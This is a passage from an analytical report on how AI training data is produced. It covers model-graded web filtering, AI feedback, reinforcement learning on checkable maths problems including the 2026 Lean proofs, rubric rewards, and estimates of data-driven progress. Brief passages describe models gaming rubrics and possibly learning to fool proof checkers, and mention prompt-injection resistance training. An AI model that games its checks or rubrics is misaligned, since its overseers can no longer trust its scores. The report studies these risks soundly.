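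Specialist subjects still need some expert labels. Meta notes that SAM 3 struggles with terms such as "platelet", although it adapts quickly after training on a few labelled examples. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), a geoscientist still had to mark snow avalanches in radar images, but a tool based on SAM made the work about 60 per cent faster in a test on 25 images.

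### Filtering the web with model-made scores

Developers used to filter web pages mainly with simple rules, such as removing pages where few lines end in punctuation. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the first large public test of a filter trained on a model's judgements.

1. Llama 3, in its 70-billion-parameter version, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value.
2. The team trained a small, fast classifier to predict these scores.
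3. The classifier scored a collection of 15 trillion tokens, and the team kept the pages that scored at least 3.

The result was FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens. Running the classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, or about a day on 250 of them. In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, training on FineWeb-Edu raised the score on a broad set of exam questions from 33 to 37 per cent, and on school science questions from 46 to 57 per cent. Models needed 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to reach an exam score that required 300 billion tokens of Matrix, another web collection. Training therefore took about an eighth as many tokens, but the method did not reduce the amount of human text needed, because the filter discarded eleven twelfths of the original collection.

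*K2-Horizon* ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two others on 7.75 billion documents. People could not have done this work at the same scale. At one minute per document, it would take about 65,000 people a full working year.

FineWeb-Edu's filter favours pages about education and history but removes many about business, finance and law, fields that AGI would have to master. Later developers have tried several ways to avoid this kind of problem. The K2-Horizon team ranked each document by the highest of its three classifier scores, so a document could rank well even if the other two scores were low. Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked them only against others on the same topic. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes larger models that score each page on several qualities, including factual accuracy and depth.

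*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate classifiers for general English, science and code. The team found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in its technical web data, a loss of 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 per cent of its unique data.

FineWeb-Edu's original instructions are still in use, however. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies them to other languages and changes only the name of the language. The instructions are to rate how useful a page would be for teaching schoolchildren, and reusing them can spread any fault in that standard to many languages.

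### AI feedback in place of human ratings

Chatbot developers first relied on people to compare pairs of answers. They trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with high predicted ratings. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model makes some of these comparisons by following written principles. In the original version, the model judged which answer was less harmful, while people still judged which was more helpful.

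Current developers combine human and AI feedback. A language model grades open-ended conversation in Olmo 3's training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a small model from Nvidia, describes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback and the use of a model to choose the best of several versions of a training problem. The main advantage of AI feedback is speed, since a model can grade millions of new answers during training. Its weakness is that the chatbot will learn any bias the grader has.

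### Errors in model-made labels

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found a bias of this kind in quality filters. They had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, 5 to 7 per cent of pages failed the filter before rewriting but passed afterwards. Yet Niklaus and colleagues found in their experiments that Wikipedia-style paraphrases were slightly worse training data than good web pages.

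Part of the bias comes from the large model whose scores the classifiers were trained to copy. When people scored 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

Such errors have reached working systems. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* team translated web pages into English from nine languages and kept those that scored well. After training had begun, it found advertisements and everyday conversations among them. The team used another model to remove 10.6 per cent of the tokens from the public version of the data, which slightly improved results in an internal test.

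The harm done by a given rate of labelling errors depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a model grades 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. In 10,000 of the pairs, the chatbot admits in the better answer that it doesn't know a fact, and guesses confidently in the worse one. The table compares a grader that makes mistakes at random with one that always prefers the confident guess but grades every other pair correctly. We assume that the chatbot learns whichever preference is more common for each kind of pair.

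| | Random errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 10,000 pairs with a guess | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels among the other 90,000 pairs | 9,000 | 0 |
| What the chatbot learns to do when it lacks a fact | Admit it | Guess |
| How often its learned preferences are correct | 100% | 90% |
| How often they match new labels from the same grader | 90% | 100% |

More labels reduce the harm from random errors. So does a majority vote of three independent graders, which would cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Neither helps with one-sided errors if all the graders share the bias. The biased grader also looks better by its own standard, as the last row shows, so a developer who measures only consistency would choose it. Reinforcement learning can worsen the damage, because the chatbot can earn higher ratings by guessing more often. A person who checked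 200 labels would find about 20 mistakes with either grader, but the biased grader's mistakes would all be of the same kind.

Experiments on web text suggest that large models tolerate random errors well. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models repeatedly on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped when compute was limited, but with enough compute, a billion-parameter model did best on the unfiltered text. Larger models also tolerated added strings of random letters, and even improved when the team added documents with the words in random order. The researchers warn that false text resembling good text could still do harm.

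The comparison put the strictest filter at a disadvantage, because it left only about 14 million tokens to train on. If the result holds at full scale, though, developers could eventually use much of the text they now discard. Between 60 and 90 per cent of web text falls below Epoch AI's quality threshold, so the usable stock could grow by a factor of 2.5 to 10. That would postpone a shortage by at most 1.3 to 3.3 years, and probably by less, because poor text is less useful than good text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a 240-trillion-token web archive without a filter might become the better choice at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 20 times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI expects to exhaust the stock of good text.

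### Paid experts and recorded work

As models took over simple labelling, companies began to pay people for harder work. Forethought reports that labelling firms such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to qualified experts, who write demonstrations and help to build training environments. An environment is a simulated task in which a model acts and receives a score. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial spreadsheets step by step, which supplies the missing record of how people make them. The start-up Mechanize builds environments from real software.

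Recordings of people at work could supply much more data, and Forethought thinks automating AI research may require recordings of researchers' screens. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, imagined every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining each task aloud. He expects that developers would still need months of recordings to begin with and that their first attempt to use them would fail.

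Employers may also refuse to hand over such records, because their methods set them apart from competitors. Forethought notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year. They spend tens of billions on compute. Some people guess, very roughly, that around 20 per cent of that compute goes into generating data, which would mean each company spends billions more on data. Even if that is right, this use of compute causes little delay. If generating data took no compute, a company would have 25 per cent more compute for everything else, which is about two months of growth at the fourfold annual rate used earlier.

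### Building training environments

A shortage of experts is harder to fix with money. Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, has a project that trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The tasks have to come from red-teamers, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Peter McIntyre, who heads the company, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He expects this could change, but said that trying to go much faster now would produce "slop".

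Models already help make new tasks. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* team started from existing programming-contest problems and had models add ideas from physics, chemistry and other sciences. One model chose the best version of each problem, and another solved it. In a separate project, a model read millions of scientific web pages, wrote a graduate-level question about each and then answered it, producing 4.3 million examples. Similarly, Google DeepMind used Gemini to turn one real scene into thousands of robot simulations.

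In all three cases, the models started from existing material, such as contest problems, scientific pages or a real scene. This is good evidence that models can multiply and vary tasks, but much weaker evidence that they can build an environment for a profession from scratch, which requires knowing which tasks matter and what counts as doing them well. Forethought forecasts that AI will design environments for AI research during a software intelligence explosion.

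### How much delay automation removes

Model-made labels have removed a delay wherever ordinary people could have supplied the labels. For example, sorting the web no longer requires waiting for 65,000 readers. Model-made labels save less time where the remaining work needs an expert.

Suppose each environment takes 100 hours of a security expert's time and 400 hours of programming, and a company can hire five experts for 2,000 hours a year each. With enough programmers, it can build 100 environments a year. Having models do all the programming would save a lot of money, but the company would still build only 100. To build more, it needs more experts or has to reduce the expert time each environment takes. If assistance made the experts 1.6 times as fast, as it did for Meta's annotators when an object was present, the company could build 160.

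A better model could reduce the expert's work much further, for example by drafting the tasks so that the expert only has to check them. But the expert would still need to do some checking until developers have good reason to trust the model's judgement in that field, because one-sided errors are hard to detect from the labels alone.

The shortage probably matters least for AI research. The relevant experts already work for the AI companies, and a program can check much of the code they write. The shortage is likely to be worse in fields such as law and medicine, where the experts work elsewhere and good results are harder to define. Automated annotation could therefore speed up AI research well before it provides the data for AGI.

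## Observed systems: training on problems whose answers can be checked

Developers need fewer experts to judge a model's work in mathematics and programming, because a program can check much of it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains on the results of these checks and produces most of its training data itself.

### One round of training

Suppose the problem is to find how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24.

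1. The model writes eight solutions. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 24 and scores it 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two match.
3. The average score is 0.25, so the two correct solutions are 0.75 above average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below.
4. The training program changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.
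5. The updated model goes on to other problems.

This checker tests only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 24 by bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, is much stricter. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks the whole argument for gaps.

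A group is useful only if it includes both successes and failures. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of that in n attempts is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to groups of eight.

| Pass rate | Chance that a group is useful | Attempts generated per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
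| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

A model moves down this table as it learns. A problem it solved a tenth of the time at the start may soon be so easy that the model needs 104 attempts to learn anything from it, and the developer then needs harder problems.

The conversion into years from earlier sections doesn't apply to this kind of data because there is no fixed stock to exhaust. But compute can run short, as can problems of the right difficulty whose answers can be checked reliably.

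### From AlphaZero to DeepSeek-R1

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world-class Go player in 2016, first learned from 30 million positions in games between people, whereas AlphaZero used none. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself and overtook the best conventional chess program after four hours. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player and each side wins about half of the games that aren't drawn.

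Mathematics has no opponent to play this role, so the training problems for AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), were built by starting from the answers. A program drew random figures and used fixed rules to deduce as many facts about them as it could. It then traced each fact back to the premises it depended on, which gave a theorem and its proof. This produced 100 million examples. In 9 million of them, the proof used an extra point or line that the theorem didn't mention, and a language model trained on these examples learned to suggest such additions. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. It was trained without human proofs, but the method only works in subjects where a program can deduce many true facts by itself.

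AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, covers more of mathematics. This language model first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. The Gemini model then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), this produced about 80 million formal statements for training. A wrong translation does little harm, since the altered statement is still a problem whose proof Lean can check.

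AlphaProof also has a way to handle problems it can't solve at first. As Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze* describes, one component writes variations of a problem, some simpler and some more general, and the system tries to prove or disprove them. Some variants have a pass rate above zero, and training on them can raise the pass rate on the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved.

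DeepSeek-R1 showed that a similar loop works for a general language model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a first version, R1-Zero, on problems with known answers and no example solutions. Its score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70. For R1, they added a few thousand demonstrations, mainly to make the reasoning readable. They later trained on about 600,000 solutions that an earlier version wrote and that passed a check, plus 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks.

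| System | Human data | Data made by the system | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of chess | 44 million games | The rules of chess |
| AlphaGeometry | Rules of deduction | 100 million theorems with proofs | The rules of deduction |
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens, 300,000 proof steps, about a million problems | 80 million formal statements and its attempts to prove them | Lean |
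| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Most of 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, and tens of thousands of problems | Its own attempts | Known answers and test cases |

Verifiable rewards can replace most human solutions, but they have not replaced human text for general models. People supplied few or no solutions to any of these systems, yet the total amount of human data rose from almost nothing to trillions of tokens. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even random chess games end in a result, and some are wins. Random tokens practically never solve a mathematics problem, so a language model with no pre-training would stay in the top row of the first table.

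### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed about points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results on ten long-standing problems. The model turned each argument into a Lean proof. The tokens needed to find the ten results would have cost about $2,000 in total.

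OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that another internal model had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked on it together for 88 hours. According to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*, they generated about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried in that effort, nearly as many as in the demonstrations for the largest K2-Horizon model.

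On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an unreleased AI model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the release covered 90 of the top 500 open mathematics problems in one ranking.

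If each of the 372 groups stands for one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. Some problems were surely much easier than others, so this isn't strictly a pass rate. Still, it suggests that many unsolved research problems are now at a difficulty such a model could learn from, at least where Lean can check the proof.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had confirmed four things.

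1. The hypothesis was stated correctly. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem that the code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

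Checking the proof took far less work than finding it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker verified the full proof in 28 minutes. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy so that code hidden in the files could not interfere. The same precaution makes sense in training, because a model that finds a way to fool the checker will learn to do it again.

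These results counter the objection that a model can only rearrange what people have already written, at least in fields with a good checker, because no human text contained the proofs. People still contributed a lot to some of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that proof doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in the year, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function.

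The proof is also a large body of new data, at about 239 million bytes according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, or some 60 million tokens at four bytes each. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. It is tiny compared with a pre-training corpus, but a checker has confirmed every step. More verified mathematics could also make later training faster. The mathematician Eom Sang-il told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove from scratch any known theorem missing from Lean's library, and he expects it to speed up as the library grows.

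Unchecked proofs were less reliable. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others the day after its October release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions at that point, but the withdrawn manuscripts had none. Training on all 722 manuscripts would have included a few false proofs, which a developer could have avoided by using only the formally checked results.

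### What the companies disclosed about training

OpenAI has said very little about how it trained the model. Its October release included ten summaries of the model's reasoning, the average compute per result and the number of problems tried, but nothing about training data or methods. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company also left out the compute used on each problem.

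OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that training of the new model began on 28 August. The Navier–Stokes proof was complete by 5 September, eight days later. Pre-training a leading model normally takes months, so this was probably further training of an existing model, most likely reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Anthropic has disclosed even less. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and his announcement didn't identify the version.

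The companies may also have trained their models on the work of mathematicians who used their products. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on a problem closely related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer, as Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI denied that its agents had looked at anyone's data to solve the problem, but it said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's usage had improved its models, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*.

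Sessions like these record how experts try ideas, get stuck and change course, which finished papers leave out. If they helped the models, some of the progress in mathematics came from human data that filled this gap, and developers would need similar data to repeat that progress in other fields. The models also had more compute for reasoning, and the Navier–Stokes agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the 2026 record is due to verifiable rewards.

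### Whether the training creates new ability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at using what it learned in pre-training. If it only improves reliability, it will stop helping once the model reliably uses everything it learned, and further progress will need better pre-training data.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for the sceptical view. The team compared models before and after reinforcement learning by how many problems they solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts.

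Suppose, for example, that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at one of two problems but causes it to stop using a rare approach that sometimes solved the other.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Pass rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average success with one attempt | 10.5% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

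*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) further supports the sceptics. Rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Random rewards didn't work on other families of models, which suggests that results from Qwen alone are a poor guide to how other models behave.

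On the other side, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that most experiments stop too soon. The team trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on the tasks where the original model had been weakest.

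Pre-training still limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Guo and colleagues gave a smaller model with 32 billion parameters the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, and it scored 47 per cent on the contest. A copy trained to imitate R1's solutions scored 73 per cent. The smaller model could evidently learn the better methods, but it didn't find them by itself. Success also depended on pre-training in the 2026 experiments with only eight training problems.

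For long arguments, it is hard to distinguish drawing out an ability from creating one. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and a model gets each right 97 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof in about 0.2 per cent of attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99.5 per cent per step, it will succeed in 37 per cent. For a proof of 1,000 steps, the same change raises the chance of success from one in 17 trillion to 0.7 per cent. The model didn't learn to do any step it had never done before, yet it can now prove theorems that were practically out of its reach. The original model had a nonzero chance of producing the longer proof, but so does random typing, so a nonzero chance is too weak a test of whether the model already had the ability.

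The sceptics therefore seem right about short contest problems and short training runs, but their results are much weaker evidence about how far long training can go. Pre-training does set a limit, but that limit can move because each round of training brings new problems within reach.

### Fields without a checker

AGI would also have to do work that no program can mark as right or wrong. Training on checkable problems could help with this work if the skills carry over by themselves, or if developers find a substitute for the checker.

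There is some evidence that, within mathematics, the method extends beyond problems where the answer is a number to match. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, writing proofs in ordinary language that three former medallists graded. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that developers could hire enough people to grade such proofs for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. An OpenAI researcher said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), and that the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train a general agent. However, a proof is still either valid or invalid, even when no program checks it.

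AI's record in mathematics is uneven. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) grants that progress has been greatest in the parts easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's proof may contain one, but it is so long that mathematicians can't yet tell. If they find important new ideas in it, that will weaken Ord's objection.

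Judgement in AI research can be partly checked. A program can measure whether a change to the training code lowers the loss, but it can't easily measure whether a line of research was worth starting. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* warns that AI systems in charge of AI research would by default concentrate on what can be measured. Patel expects progress on measurable work to be enough for rapid progress overall.

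Software can also check only some parts of legal work. It can confirm that a cited case exists and that a quotation is accurate, but not that an argument will persuade a judge.

Management decisions are harder to train on in this way. Eight attempts at each of Olmo 3's 105,000 problems would make 840,000 attempts. If the effects of a management decision took a year to appear, that many attempts would require 840,000 company-years, and no company can repeat a year to try a different decision.

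A simulated company would be much faster, but Transformer reports that sceptics see this approach as circular, because models don't understand messy real situations well enough to simulate them and won't until they have data from those situations. The sceptics also cite a case study of self-driving cars by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Developers of these cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but it took decades instead of hours, because safety limits how quickly a car can learn from real roads.

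Tom Davidson of Forethought is more hopeful. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Davidson argues that an AI that could quickly pick up law, games and drug discovery would have mastered learning itself. A small amount of real-world data might then be enough for each new job. This description of such an AI is plausible, but current training on mathematics hasn't yet been shown to produce one. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

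### Rubrics as a substitute for the checker

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and another model uses it to score the answer. For a legal memorandum, it might award three points for naming the controlling case and two for addressing the best opposing argument, and deduct five for an invented citation. The rest of the training loop stays the same.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medicine and science. A strong model wrote a separate rubric for each question, usually based on a good reference answer. A smaller model trained with these rubrics scored up to about 30 per cent higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than one trained with a grader that gave only an overall mark. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours the method. The gain was about 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, which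 does not use rubrics.

Moonshot used a related method for Kimi K2. The model compares its own answers to open-ended requests against a set of rubrics, and the team keeps training it as a judge on tasks with verifiable results. This training is meant to improve its judgment on open-ended requests too. The approach is sensible, but checkable tasks can't reveal a bias that affects only the model's judgment of open-ended answers.

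A model can also exploit a rubric. A legal memo can mention the controlling case, the opposing argument and every other item on the list, and still miss the point that would decide the dispute. Reinforcement learning will push the model toward such answers if they score well. To avoid this kind of exploitation, DeepSeek's team scored R1-Zero's reasoning with fixed rules rather than a neural network.

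Experts can write better rubrics, but this brings back the human work that verifiable rewards had removed. OpenAI needed 262 doctors to write the criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, whereas Lean's kernel can check proofs of any number of new theorems without anyone writing new criteria. A developer who moves from mathematics to medicine or law therefore has to keep paying experts for their judgement as the model improves, and those experts have to be good enough to find the faults in its best answers.

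## Retrospective estimates of how much progress came from data

Researchers can also estimate how much of AI's past progress came from data. Their method resembles growth accounting in economics, which divides a country's growth among labour, capital and a remainder called productivity. In AI, researchers can measure compute better than any other input, and they usually call the remainder algorithmic progress.

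According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, and the size of training sets 2.5-fold. These rates overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied. A larger dataset already counts as more compute under the 6ND rule, and a better dataset of the same size usually counts as a better algorithm.

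### How better data becomes "algorithmic progress"

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ operations to train a model that scores 60 per cent on a test. A year later, the developer removes spam and duplicates from the training data, changes nothing else, and finds that half as many operations give the same score. With more chips, the developer also trains a larger model on the clean data, using 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training an equally good model on the old data would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is called the larger model's effective compute.

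| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual compute | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | two doublings |
| Efficiency | 1 | 2 | one doubling |
| Effective compute | 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | three doublings |

Growth accounting attributes two thirds of this progress to compute and one third to algorithms, although the training algorithm did not change. An outside researcher who knows only each model's compute, score and release date cannot correct this error.

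Distillation and synthetic data cause a further problem, because researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the teacher's compute, even though DistilBERT couldn't have existed without the teacher.

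### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

L = A/(N × e^(mt))^a + B/(D × e^(nt))^b

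Here t is the time in years, and m and n are the rates at which models and data become more effective. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if effective data doubled every 12 months and effective model size every 28 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a median estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the median rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The paper also found that growth in the compute used contributed even more to progress than efficiency gains did.

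The "effective data" in this formula rises if developers clean their text, but also if a new architecture learns more from the same text, so it doesn't measure data quality. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, wrote in 2026 that most of the measured gain had appeared on the data side, but that small changes to the fitting procedure could move it to the model side.

Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study of image recognition that estimated data's contribution separately. It used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 per cent of the gains, compute for 30 to 55 per cent, and larger datasets for 10 to 30 per cent, though gains from better datasets would still have been counted under algorithms.

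*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency from benchmark scores instead of loss. Models in one family, such as Meta's LLaMA, are built in similar ways and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them shows how many points extra compute adds. Researchers can then convert a year of other improvements into an equivalent increase in compute. With LLaMA as the reference family, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.18 points on the paper's scale, and a year of other improvements added 0.30. The yearly improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.30/0.18), or about five, with an interval of 2 to 10. The estimate excludes distilled models but includes gains from better data.

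In 2026, Ho guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He points out that algorithms alone can't easily explain this rate. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so tenfold annual progress would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale are both important parts of the explanation.

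All these estimates could also be biased. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that some developers have better algorithms and data than others, and that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. Agreement between estimates isn't much reassurance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses three well-known figures that all imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, but they measure different things.

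### An experiment that varied data and models separately

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that core training methods and architectures had hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while developers had made models and datasets larger and improved the data. He proposed experiments to test this.

Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of web pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

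At the largest budget, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain that would result if the two multiplied. The gains must therefore overlap, and the share due to data depends on which improvement comes first. The table gives each share on a logarithmic scale, so that successive gains add up.

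| Order | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Share due to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data improves first | 12× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe improves first | 4× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | | | 72% |

These gains are fairly modest when converted to time. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 12-fold gain equals about 18 months of growth and a fourfold gain about 10 months. If the result held for large models, six years of better data selection would therefore have brought a given level of performance forward by 10 to 18 months.

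This may not hold at the scale of DeepSeek's larger model, which used about a million times as much compute as the largest models in this experiment. Patel and Han think that small models benefit more from clean data because they have little capacity to waste, which fits the finding by Mohri and colleagues that larger models tolerate poor text. The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and patents, scored much lower than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

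The experiment also leaves out synthetic data and work by paid experts, so the full contribution of data could be larger. Most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl. Better selection can't keep producing gains this large indefinitely, because the archive contains a limited amount of good text.

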